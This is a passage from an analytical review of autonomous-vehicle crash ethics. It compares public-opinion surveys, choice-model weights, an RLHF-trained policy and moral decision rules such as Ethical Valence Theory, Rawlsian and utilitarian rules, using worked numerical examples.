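The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that vehicles should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain a separate question about each factor. About half had to choose which group the vehicle should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On gender, 87.7% of the people without this option chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with the option chose equal treatment.

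Bigman and Gray illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. If a website forced people to choose between killing black and white pedestrians, the results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars programmed to discriminate by race.

In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the wording makes the third option more attractive, because only the first two mention killing. The third could be described just as accurately as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people.

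Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 people, the third option was a vehicle that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points compared with the first study. (The printed version of their reply misstates this as a fall "to 27%".) On lawfulness the majority switched, with 53.1% preferring to save people who were obeying the law.

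In a third study, 993 people chose which of two vehicles should be allowed on the road. The first vehicle's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the second's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first was chosen by 89.9%. This result is less decisive than it looks because the second vehicle combined all three personal characteristics, so someone who wanted to favour children but not the rich had to accept both or neither.

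Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after their 13 decisions, one for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, but not for age, number of lives, species or lawfulness. Social status was the only factor with a real reversal, as people had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the sliders.

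The sliders were also flawed because they often started at an estimate based on the user's earlier decisions, which may have made the two sets of answers more similar. Almost all users moved at least one slider, but for one factor, only about a third moved the slider. The pattern was similar among users who moved the slider in question, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

"Equal treatment" also leaves open what the vehicle should do. Suppose it is heading for a woman and can only save her by swerving into a man. Choosing at random gives each the same chance of survival. Staying on course kills the woman every time, although her gender plays no part in the decision. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, call both policies impartial, meaning that they ignore personal characteristics. They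 argue that impartiality only excludes certain reasons for a choice, so designers must add a rule that selects an action.

Their 102 participants each judged nine dilemma situations. In each, the impartial option was to do nothing, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Participants chose it 76% of the time when it meant doing nothing, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. The sample is small, but the same people judged all three versions, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain the result.

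Ethical Valence Theory has the same gap, because the vehicle needs a tie-breaker when two people have the same valence and the same expected harm. These answers suggest that most people would accept staying on course as the tie-breaker.

### Choices under risk and in virtual reality

Real traffic seldom offers a choice between two certain deaths. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each person saw one situation in which an automated vehicle was driving between two other road users, and could move the vehicle left or right in 99 small steps. The chance of a collision was very small, and smallest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

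When each neighbouring car held one person, people placed the vehicle in the middle, where a vehicle designed only to avoid collisions would stay. When the numbers were unequal, they moved it away from the car with more people, by about 2.2 steps for each unit increase in the ratio of passengers. They accepted a higher total chance of a crash so that the more likely crash would kill fewer people.

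Other participants imagined themselves riding in the automated vehicle. They moved it by about 1.6 steps per unit, raising their own risk of death to protect a larger number of strangers. The difference from the first group was not statistically significant, but it could still be real, since the figures are compatible with anything from about 2.1 steps less to 1 step more. To check that people understood the task, Krügel and Uhl followed up with 108 of the participants, and 92% correctly answered that the middle was the safest place for the vehicle.

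These results seem to conflict with those of Bonnefon and colleagues, whose participants preferred a car that protected them, but the two studies posed different choices. Those participants were thinking about a certain death and a purchase, while the people in Germany were giving up a little safety in a car they weren't asked to buy. The people in Germany knew only that the risk was "very small", so designers cannot use their answers to estimate how much extra risk passengers would accept.

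The German study also bears on whether a valence for vulnerable road users counts their frailty twice. Every collision in the study was fatal, so a cyclist and a car passenger would suffer the same harm. Participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.088 when there was one person on each side). Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could justify any extra room. The small size of the difference suggests that much of the public's concern for cyclists is about how badly they get hurt.

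Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended this research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. They found very similar preferences across cultures, and the vast majority of participants in every country did not simply minimise the probability of accidents. This result is more hopeful for a shared standard than the Moral Machine's three clusters. The clusters differed over features like age, gender and status, which people may have less occasion to disagree about when they are asked how to distribute risk in traffic.

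Other experiments support the idea that people respond to probabilities. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), participants were more likely to save the pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk of injury rose, and that risk usually did not have to match the driver's for them to do so. However, in an earlier survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants wanted the vehicle to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this produced the best result for everyone.

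Bergmann and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, used virtual reality to make dilemmas on the road more vivid. Participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. They also considered the possible victims' ages, and would drive onto a pavement if this saved more lives.

Someone wearing a headset knows that nobody will be hurt, so self-sacrifice is easy. Virtual reality is also probably better evidence of what a person does at the last moment than of what she would want a programmer to decide months in advance. A designer who wants the vehicle to behave like a good driver might care about that evidence, but a designer looking for a rule that the public has thought through has less reason to.

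### Turning trade-offs into weights

A vehicle may have to break a traffic law to avoid a crash, or choose between a pedestrian who ran out carelessly and one on a crossing. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate how relevant different considerations were in a range of such traffic scenarios. The ratings show what people care about but not how much of one value they would give up for another.

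Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 89 people at a Dutch university. Each participant received 24 written scenarios and, in each one, chose one of two vehicle actions or neither. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental harm. Each attribute had four levels. For physical harm, these were no harm, minor injury, severe injury and death.

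A choice model works backwards from people's choices to a weight for every level. The utility of an action is the sum of its weights:

utility of an action = sum over attributes of (weight of the level that applies)

The model then converts the difference in utility into a probability. Leaving aside the option of choosing neither, which people used only 3.4% of the time, the formula is:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(utility of B − utility of A))

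Two actions with the same utility each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If one action's utility is higher by 1, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. The software searches for the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose an automated vehicle must either injure a child without breaking the law or run a red light and injure a person over 80, with everything else equal. In life-threatening scenarios, the weight for harming a child is −1.30, compared with 0 for a person over 80. The weight for a severe traffic violation is −1.87, compared with 0 for a legal action. Injuring the child therefore has the higher utility by 0.57, and the model predicts that about 64% of people would let the vehicle do so. Few people would say this if a researcher asked them directly. A choice model can thus reveal preferences that direct questions may miss,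 but its predictions depend heavily on accurate weights.

#### The rule that puts physical harm first

The model by Gros and colleagues first divides outcomes into two groups, one with no injury or a minor injury and the other with severe injury or death. If the two actions fall into different groups, the vehicle takes the less harmful one, regardless of the law, the victim's age or any other factor. The weights apply only when both actions fall into the same group.

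This rule is plausible, but the main experiment did not test it. Physical harm had dominated people's choices in a pilot study, so Gros and colleagues never put a minor injury and a severe one in the same question. The rule puts physical harm first, but it treats disability and death as the same level of harm, so it does not prioritize saving lives over preventing disability.

With these weights, the model predicts that about 68% of people would choose killing a pedestrian who ran into the road without looking over severely injuring a blameless person on a crossing. The killing has a utility of −0.70, all from the death, because the pedestrian's full responsibility contributes 0. The injury has a utility of −1.44, with +0.45 from the injury itself and −1.89 from the person's lack of responsibility. Yet when Gros and colleagues asked which attributes should always count, every participant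 named physical harm and only 15% named moral responsibility.

People may care about blame more than they admit. The weights may also be unreliable, since a minor traffic violation has a worse weight than a moderate one, and harming someone aged 20 to 49 a worse weight than harming a child. In the model for life-threatening scenarios, 13 pairs of weights were also so strongly correlated that the data could hardly separate them. Gros and colleagues removed or merged several weights before they tested the model's predictions.

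#### Why severe injury has a positive weight

The weight of 0.45 for severe injury is positive, which taken literally means that people wanted the vehicle to injure someone severely. Gros and colleagues don't explain the sign. The most likely explanation is that the zero point is arbitrary, because every action in the life-threatening scenarios caused either a severe injury or a death. Adding the same number to both weights would not change any comparison between two such actions, and the model's constants could absorb the effect on the option of choosing neither. Only the gap of 1.15 between the weights for injury and death is then meaningful. It implies that 76% of people would choose the injury over the death if everything else were equal, which is plausible.

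The weights are only safe together with the first-stage rule, which prevents the software from comparing a severe injury at 0.45 with an uninjured person at 0. An engineer who copied the weights without the rule could build software that ranks the injury as the better outcome.

#### What the model can predict

Gros and colleagues tested the simplified model on answers they had not used to fit it, and it predicted 63.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement among participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

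The modest accuracy may reflect moral disagreement more than a poor model. If people split 65 to 35 on every question, even a perfect model of the average person would predict only 65% of answers correctly. This disagreement appeared in a group that was 78% students, with 80% aged 18 to 24. Only 8% of the group relied mainly on a car, so the group's average view could easily differ from that of the people who would ride in automated vehicles.

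Designers also cannot copy these weights directly into Ethical Valence Theory. That theory multiplies expected harm by a valence weight, so a preference for children counts for more when the injury is worse. Gros and colleagues add the weight for age to the weight for harm, so a child's age makes the same difference whether the vehicle disables the child or kills her. Their results also conflict with the six-class table, which ranks people over 65 above younger adults, because the Dutch participants were much more reluctant to harm someone aged 20 to 49 than someone over 80.

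### Learning from pairwise preferences

Designers can also skip the list of attributes and train software directly on people's comparisons. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method commonly used to train chatbots. Two raters compared pairs of vehicle behaviours in crash scenarios and indicated which was more ethically appropriate. A reward model learned to score the preferred behaviour higher, using the same formula that choice models use to turn differences in utility into probabilities. A second program, the policy, then learned by trial and error whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right to earn the most reward. The reward model's score made up 70% of that reward, and fixed safety terms made up the rest.

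Mbrice and colleagues compared the policy's choices with utilitarian labels, which marked the action that would kill the fewest pedestrians in each of 200 scenarios. The policy matched the label in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained the policy on a fixed reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. No whole number of cases out of 40 gives that percentage, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. They conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the policy faithfully learned this preference.

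The raters' preference for self-sacrifice probably explains only part of the trained policy's behavior. It does not explain why the policy never swerved left, although this was the correct action in half of the scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues also found that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the ratings, which points to a training failure. The utilitarian label counts only pedestrians, so a vehicle that killed its own passengers to spare everyone on foot would often match it.

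Even if the policy had learned perfectly, two raters could show very little about the public. If only 30% of people preferred self-sacrifice, two people chosen at random would still both prefer it 9% of the time. The raters were not a random sample either, since Mbrice and colleagues chose them from a college population for their lack of formal training in ethics. The researchers accept that their finding concerns this pair and that a larger group might differ.

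The experiment is more useful as a warning about the method, which builds whatever the raters happen to favour into the vehicle. A company that hires a few raters has therefore chosen a moral position without having to state it. With a choice model, an inspector can at least see from the weights that the vehicle penalises harm to a child more than harm to an old man. A learned score has no such weights to read, so the inspector would have to infer the vehicle's priorities from its behaviour.

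### What the methods agree on, and what depends on the question

The most consistent result is that people want vehicles to save more lives rather than fewer. It appears in the early surveys, the Moral Machine and the German study of risk. In Bigman and Gray's first study, whether to save more lives or fewer was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most popular answer. The two raters in the 2026 experiment are the exception, but they are weak evidence against this result.

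People also largely agree that vehicles should ignore gender, fitness and social status when a study lets them say so. A designer who takes public opinion seriously therefore has good reason to leave these features out of the valences, even though people show preferences about all three when forced to choose.

Support for staying on course depends on the alternatives. It was weak on the Moral Machine, where other differences usually gave people a reason to choose. It was much stronger in the study by Paulo and colleagues, where it let people avoid picking a victim by age, gender or status. These results are compatible if people treat staying on course as a tie-breaker rather than a goal in itself.

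Age is the hardest case, because the answer changes with the format:

| What people could choose | Source | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the younger group or the older group | Awad and colleagues | Strong preference for saving the young |
| Any point on a slider, with equality in the middle | Awad and colleagues | Most common setting was not equality |
| Save the young, save the old, or treat them equally | Bigman and Gray, first study | 77.3% chose equality |
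| The same, but with the third option described as deciding whom to kill without considering personal features | Bigman and Gray, second study | 61.1% chose equality |
| Save the child, save the elderly person, or follow a specific impartial rule | Paulo and colleagues | 41.2% chose the impartial rule |

In the last three rows, fewer people choose impartiality as the question makes the consequences for the child clearer. The samples and wording differ, so Paulo and colleagues are right to warn against comparing the percentages too closely. But the drop from 77% to 41% is large enough to reverse the majority.

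In their reply, Awad and colleagues consider two explanations. People may have one stable view that each method captures differently, or they may not have settled on a view. Some of the Dutch students' comments fit the second explanation. Students were unsure how to apply judgements about age consistently, and some admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. If many people are in this position, a valence for age depends as much on the questionnaire's design as on the public's values. A better survey could ask the same people about both the general principle and the concrete crash, show them where their answers conflict, and let them revise either answer.

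## Moral profiles: how the same facts lead to different decisions

Even if everyone agreed on the valences, the vehicle would still need a moral profile, which is the rule for weighing them against the claims. Evans and colleagues published two profiles in 2020 and adapted three more rules from moral theories in 2023. Given the same street and harm estimates, the vehicle hits a child under some of these rules and a wall under others. The result often depends less on the moral idea behind a rule than on details such as whether the software counts cars or people.

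### How the vehicle scores its options

The vehicle plans with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions whose results are uncertain. A state describes the vehicle's position, direction, speed and steering angle. In each state the vehicle can choose from a fixed set of actions, and each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. The version by de Moura and colleagues has 15 actions, each of which combines slowing down, holding speed or speeding up with one of five steering rates.

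A reward function scores every step. The vehicle loses points for straying from its route, arriving late, breaking a traffic rule or getting too close to someone. The planner also has to look ahead, because an action that scores well now can lead to trouble a second later. It multiplies future points by a discount constant between 0 and 1, so that later points count for less, and calculates:

value of a state = highest result, over all actions, of [reward now + discount × sum over next states of (probability × value of the next state)]

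Suppose that braking loses 1 point now and has a 90% chance of leading to a state worth 10 points and a 10% chance of leading to one worth nothing. Carrying on gains 2 points now but has a 50% chance of leading to each state. With a discount constant of 0.9, braking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9, or 7.1, and carrying on is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5, or 6.5, so the vehicle brakes. The planner repeats this calculation for every state until the values stop changing, then stores the best action for each.

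In ordinary driving, the planner discards any action that ends in a collision. If every action does, the vehicle is in a dilemma situation and the moral profile determines its choice. De Moura and colleagues also have the planner work backwards, so that it recognises a state as critical if an action available there leads to a later state with no safe action. Evans and colleagues apply the profile to a single step because they assume the crash follows immediately.

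### Risk-averse altruism and threshold egoism

The first of the 2020 profiles, risk-averse altruism, protects the road user with the highest valence as long as the vehicle's own passengers do not face a severe risk. The pseudo-code published by Evans and colleagues amounts to four steps:

1. Estimate the harm to every road user from every available action.
2. Keep only the actions that do not put the passengers at severe risk.
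3. If any actions remain, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the road user with the highest valence. If several are equally good for that person, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the passengers.
4. If no actions remain, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the passengers.

The idea is that a passenger may accept some injury to protect someone else, but not death or a seriously disabling injury. Evans and colleagues think this could calm public fears about "killer cars".

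Under threshold egoism, the vehicle protects its passengers as long as nobody with a higher valence faces a severe risk. If somebody does, it minimises the expected harm to the people with higher valences. Evans and colleagues suggest that society might accept this profile more readily if the valences gave priority to small children, the elderly or disabled people.

Evans and colleagues place both profiles on a spectrum of more and less self-interested ways of choosing. Neither profile closely matches a traditional moral theory, and they did not intend one to. They concede that switching completely from protecting one person to protecting another may look extreme, since a rule could reduce harm to both.

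### The three-way collision at two speeds

On the simulated street from 2020, the child on foot has the highest valence, the oncoming Citroën with two people in it comes second, and the automated BMW with three comes third. Evans and colleagues ran the simulation with the BMW starting at 15 m/s and again at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), and published these expected harms:

| Starting speed | BMW's manoeuvre | BMW's passengers | Citroën's passengers | Child on foot |
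|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Left, into the Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Straight, into the child | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Right, into the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Left, into the Citroën | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Straight, into the child | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Right, into the wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

At the faster speed, the BMW would hit the child at 14.1 m/s, the wall at 14.2 m/s or the Citroën at a combined 23.1 m/s. Evans and colleagues class all three crashes as severe. Under risk-averse altruism, no action passes the test in the second step, so the BMW minimises the harm to its own passengers. It runs over the child, which gives its passengers their lowest harm figure, 2.46. Under threshold egoism, the child and the people in the Citroën have higher valences and face a severe risk, so the BMW minimises the harm to them.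 It hits the wall, which reduces the harm figure to 0 for the Citroën and 1.57 for the child.

At the slower speed, the BMW would hit the child at 5.63 m/s or the wall at 6.07 m/s, both below the severity thresholds. Because neither collision counts as severe, the altruistic vehicle can now protect the child by hitting the wall, while the egoistic vehicle protects its passengers by running over the child.

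The names therefore describe the profiles' behavior only in mild crashes. In severe crashes, the altruistic vehicle protects its passengers and the egoistic vehicle protects other people. A buyer who chose "altruism" to protect children would get the opposite in the crashes most likely to kill a child.

The profiles agree in a narrow range of speeds. If the BMW would hit either the child or the wall at the same speed, and that speed is between the thresholds of 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for a frontal crash, the child's risk is severe and the passengers' risk is not, so both profiles select the wall. A threshold has to be set somewhere, but just above 28 km/h this one makes the altruistic vehicle select the child instead, even though the passengers' risk is only slightly higher.

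#### Whose change in speed counts as severe

The published result for the altruistic vehicle depends on how the software measures severity. The worked example uses the combined speed of the two road users, while the pseudo-code uses the change in the BMW's own velocity, which is the better measure.

At the faster speed, both tests result in the vehicle hitting the child, but for different reasons. The model assumes that hitting her does not hurt the BMW's passengers, yet the worked example treats the crash as a serious risk to them. Under the pseudo-code, only running over the child passes the safety test, so when the vehicle is then supposed to choose whatever is best for her, hitting her is the only option left.

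At the slower speed, the two tests lead to different crashes. A collision with the Citroën would change the BMW's velocity by 5.10 m/s, well below the threshold, so the pseudo-code allows all three manoeuvres. The child's expected harm is 0.56 whether the BMW swerves left or right. The tie-breaker then favours the BMW's passengers, who do better against the Citroën (4.08) than against the wall (4.86). The altruistic vehicle therefore drives head-on into a car carrying a minor and an elderly person, which produces the highest expected harm of any option. The profile protects only the road user with the highest valence, here the child, so the people with the next-highest valence get no protection when she is equally safe either way.

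#### A gap in the egoistic profile

Evans and colleagues published no pseudo-code for threshold egoism, and its one-sentence definition can be read in two ways. If the pedestrian is 40 years old, the BMW now outranks the pedestrian, because an adult on foot belongs to a lower class than a child in a car. Only the Citroën outranks the BMW.

At the faster speed, a programmer could exclude the action that would seriously endanger the Citroën, then choose the best remaining action for the BMW's passengers, in which case the BMW would run over the pedestrian. Another could reason that a person with a higher valence faces a severe risk in one of the possible crashes, so the vehicle must minimise the harm to that person. The BMW would then hit the wall, because going straight still leaves a 10% chance of hitting the Citroën. In the original example both readings lead to the wall, which may be why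 the gap is easy to miss.

### Minimising the largest harm

In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues add valences to three rules that de Moura and colleagues had tested without them. The first is the Rawlsian rule, which makes the largest expected harm to anyone as small as possible. With valences, the vehicle selects the action with the lowest score:

score of an action = largest value, among road users, of (valence weight × expected harm)

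Three limits apply. First, the vehicle must keep obeying the traffic code. Evans and colleagues argue that the code already settles conflicting claims in normal traffic, so anyone harmed by a vehicle that abandoned it could reasonably call the decision unfair, and might sue. Second, the vehicle must not endanger people who had no part in creating the danger. For example, it may never drive onto the pavement, because pedestrians there have not chosen to take part in road traffic. Third, while reducing the largest harm, it must keep everyone else's expected harm below a danger threshold.

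The limit on breaking traffic law reverses the position Evans and colleagues took in 2020, when they wanted a vehicle in a dilemma situation to break the traffic code if this would prevent harm to people. This change could determine what the BMW does on the simulated street. A swerve into the oncoming lane would usually be illegal and would endanger uninvolved people in another car. If the BMW also had to cross a pavement to reach the wall, the limits would rule out both swerves before the software compared any harms, and the only remaining option would be to hit the child.

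The danger threshold can similarly affect the decision. Evans and colleagues do not set it, because the detailed crash data it requires are mostly privately held. They add that if the risk is too high to bring everyone below the threshold, the valences can determine who most needs protection. If designers used the existing severity thresholds, the BMW could keep everyone below them at the slower speed, and the rule would work normally. At the faster speed it could not, so the child's high valence would take priority and the BMW would hit the wall.

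The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a Rawlsian rule for collisions, and *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues against it. A general problem with such rules is that they ignore how many people suffer the largest harm. If the choice is between a harm of 12.7 to one person and a harm of 12.6 to each of three people, the rule protects the one person. A defender can reply that nobody should have to bear a greater harm merely because she is alone. That reply is strongest when the difference between the harms is large, but here the difference is smaller than the error in any injury estimate.

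### Counting cars or counting people

The second rule from 2023, the utilitarian one, minimises the weighted sum of expected harms. The chapter does not apply either rule to the 2020 street, so the scores below are a new calculation from the published tables. The calculation gives everyone a weight of 1 and leaves out the three limits on the Rawlsian rule.

| Starting speed | BMW hits | Sum, each car counted once | Sum, each person counted | Largest expected harm |
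|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Citroën | 23.71 | 52.87 | 15.12 |
| 15 m/s | Child | 16.71 | 23.31 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.21 | 39.49 | 12.64 |
| 7.5 m/s | Citroën | 14.40 | 32.32 | 9.76 |
| 7.5 m/s | Child | 6.71 | 10.03 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 5.42 | 15.14 | 4.86 |

If each car counts once, hitting the wall gives the smallest total harm at both speeds. If each person counts, the BMW's figure is added three times and the Citroën's twice, and hitting the child gives the smallest total. This assumes that everyone in a car suffers the same harm, because the tables give only one figure per car. Minimising the largest harm also means hitting the child at both speeds.

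A utilitarian has an obvious reason to count people, since a car has no well-being. But the 2023 formula adds up harms to "road users", and it is unclear whether a car with three people in it is one road user or three. Two engineers could therefore both program the utilitarian rule in good faith and send the BMW in different directions. The engineer who counts people would agree with the Rawlsian at both speeds.

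A second person in the BMW changes the car's choice from hitting the wall to hitting the child. With one person in the BMW and two in the Citroën, hitting the wall gives the lower total harm, summed over people, but with two people in each car, hitting the child does. A parent who picks up a friend on the way to work would therefore reverse the car's decision.

#### How much weight changes the answer

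The tables give an inconsistent chance of success for swerves. Correcting it from 80% to 90% raises the expected harm to the BMW's passengers from steering into the wall to 14.22 at the faster speed and 5.46 at the slower one. The correction changes none of the choices above. It matters most for the Rawlsian rule, under which hitting the child had been the better choice by a margin of only 0.07 at the faster speed.

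With the corrected figures, a small valence weight for the child is enough to change the Rawlsian choice. The BMW turns to the wall if the child's weight is above about 1.13 at the faster speed or 1.21 at the slower one. Under the utilitarian rule that counts people, the weight must be much larger, about 2.9 and 2.8 respectively. A designer who gave children a weight of 1.5 would protect this child under the Rawlsian rule but not under the utilitarian one.

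Better injury estimates could have the same effect as a valence. If the child's chance of serious injury in the faster crash were just over 20%, and the passengers' chance stayed at the 10% that the published scores imply, the Rawlsian rule would select the wall even without a valence weight. Both chances are probably well above 10% at that speed, so the result would depend on the gap between them.

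*Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2022) develops a method that combines crash data with ethical theory. It examines how different views about acting in one's own interest would apply in three scenarios, and concludes that a fuller understanding of the vehicle's options and their consequences can reduce disagreement between theories and help people find compromises. On the simulated street, better data could lead both the Rawlsian and the utilitarian who counts cars to choose the wall, but it would not settle whether to count cars or people.

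### The egalitarian rule

Because the utilitarian rule can load nearly all the harm onto one person, the third rule builds a measure of disparity into the sum:

score of an action = sum over road users of (valence weight × variance × expected harm)

The vehicle again selects the lowest score. Variance normally measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, but the chapter does not specify which numbers to use. Evans and colleagues write of the variance "of the action being evaluated for the road user" and call it a measure of disparity between actions. A programmer could compare one person's harm with everyone else's in the same crash, or compare it across the possible crashes.

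The formula does not define "variance", but the scores published in the earlier paper by de Moura and colleagues match one way of calculating it. This calculation takes each road user's expected harm, subtracts the average for all road users in that crash, squares the difference and multiplies it by the expected harm. With equal weights, the same calculation on the 2020 street gives about 665 for hitting the child and 805 for hitting the wall at the faster speed, and 26 and 46 at the slower speed, so the BMW hits the child at both speeds. If the variance instead measures how much each road user's harm differs between the three manoeuvres, the BMW hits the wall at both speeds.

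Under the first interpretation, the rule can also favour a much worse crash. If a crash harms everyone equally, nobody's harm differs from the average, so the crash scores zero however severe the harm is. A crash that bruises one person and spares everyone else scores above zero, so the vehicle would choose the crash that harms everyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, because making the better off worse off can reduce inequality without helping anyone.

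De Moura and colleagues ran into this problem in their own simulation. Two pedestrians, P1 and P2, step into the road, an oncoming car blocks the other lane, and the egalitarian rule has to choose an action. Two of its options were:

| Option | Automated vehicle | P1 | Oncoming car | P2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed while steering | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Speed up while steering | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

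The vehicle speeds up, although this is worse for every road user in the table. The second pedestrian goes from no expected harm to almost as much as the first, and the rule favors this because it makes the two more equal. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this policy had worse consequences than the other two and suggest trying a measure other than variance. The 2023 chapter mentions an alternative, the plain difference from the average, but keeps variance in the formula.

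Measuring inequality by the plain difference instead would not remove the flaw, because that difference is also zero when everyone suffers equally. A safer design would first discard any action that is worse for everyone than some other action, then consider equality. Adding a separate penalty for inequality to the total harm, instead of multiplying the two, would also stop a disaster that harms everyone equally from scoring zero.

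### Whether there is a dilemma at all

In the same simulation, the egalitarian, contractarian and utilitarian vehicles all hit a pedestrian, at 4.5, 4.0 and 3.1 m/s respectively. The rules differed more in impact speed than in who was hit. The comparison is imperfect because the tables for the three rules give different expected harms for the same first action. This is probably because each rule also governs the later steps.

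The contractarian rule in that paper differed slightly from the one published in 2023. The vehicle first found the action that distributed harm most equally, then reduced the largest harm only if nobody else's harm increased. In the 2020 street scenario, this version also has the vehicle hit the child at both speeds, because that spreads the expected harm most evenly among the three parties. It would not then switch to the wall, because that would increase the harm to the BMW's passengers.

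A more basic choice was how hard the vehicle could brake. It was travelling at about 4 m/s (14 km/h) when the emergency began, and the strongest braking in its list of actions was 1 m/s², so it needed 8 metres to stop. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at 7 m/s² or more and would stop from that speed in little over a metre, not counting any delay before the brakes act. With realistic brakes, the vehicle might have stopped in time, and no moral theory would have been needed to choose its action.

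How far ahead the vehicle plans can also change its decision. In one of the test runs by de Moura and colleagues without a built-in dilemma, the vehicle planned four steps, or two seconds, ahead. It began to steer around the pedestrians, became trapped and hit the wall beyond the pavement. When it planned five steps ahead, it found a safe path. Planning the extra half-second raised the total computing time from 60 to 802 seconds, because each step can multiply the number of possible paths by up to 15. De Moura and colleagues propose examining only the most probable next states, which would let the vehicle plan further ahead without checking every path.

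These technical limits deserve as much scrutiny as the moral profile. A regulator who examined only the profile would learn whom the vehicle protects when it has no safe options left, but not how often poor planning puts it in that position. Relatedly, Robinson and colleagues warn against designing vehicles to copy the most ethical human driver, because an automated vehicle may have options that a human does not.

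### Two versions of Kant

Turning a theory into code can also change it. Mbrice and colleagues, who trained software on two raters' judgements, wrote rules for a utilitarian and a Kantian vehicle and applied both to the same 200 crash scenarios. The utilitarian rule, which minimises the number of pedestrians hit, keeps the vehicle on course in 60 scenarios. The Kantian rule keeps it on course in all 200, so the two rules disagree in 140 scenarios, or 70%.

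Much of this disagreement comes from representing Kant's ethics as a duty never to swerve. Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A vehicle that swerves into an empty lane uses nobody as a means, but that duty still forbids it. The same paper contains a second Kantian formula, an optional penalty of 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian. It doesn't penalize swerving where there are no pedestrians, so a vehicle following it could take the empty lane.

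On the 2020 street, the first Kantian rule would make the BMW drive straight into the child. The second would penalise none of the three manoeuvres, because both swerves lead away from the only pedestrian and going straight is not a swerve, so the vehicle would need another rule to choose among them. A manufacturer that advertised a "Kantian" setting could therefore mean a car that always hits the child, or one that leaves the choice to the rest of its software.

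## Sharing risk in ordinary driving

The moral profiles apply only once the vehicle can no longer avoid harming somebody, but ordinary driving also shifts risk between people. Designers therefore have to decide whether to use moral weighing only in emergencies or all the time.

### When the weighing starts

In the 2020 version of Ethical Valence Theory, weighing begins only when every available action would break a duty to somebody, and valences play no part until then. In the 2023 version, Evans and colleagues put valence weights into the reward that guides all driving. In simplified form:

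reward for one step = progress − penalties for breaking traffic rules − sum over nearby road users of (valence weight × penalty for being too close)

Suppose a vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Passing at once earns 5 points for progress and has a closeness penalty of 3. Staying behind earns 1 point and has a closeness penalty of 1. If the cyclist's weight is 1, passing scores 2 and waiting scores 0, so the vehicle passes. If her weight is 2.5, passing scores −2.5 and waiting scores −1.5, so it waits. The decision changes at a weight of 2.

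The main argument for weighing risks all the time is that ordinary driving decisions help cause emergencies. A vehicle that passes a cyclist closely may have to choose a second later between hitting her and hitting an oncoming car, and leaving a wider gap would have avoided that choice.

The drawback is that a disputed valence has far more influence when it applies on every trip. Under the six-class table from 2020, a vehicle would leave less room for a 40-year-old pedestrian than for a 70-year-old on every street. Weights that depend only on the type of road user are easier to defend in ordinary driving. The reward also lets enough progress outweigh any degree of closeness to other road users, so a vehicle running late might accept a gap it would otherwise reject. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this.

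### Dilemmas or everyday traffic

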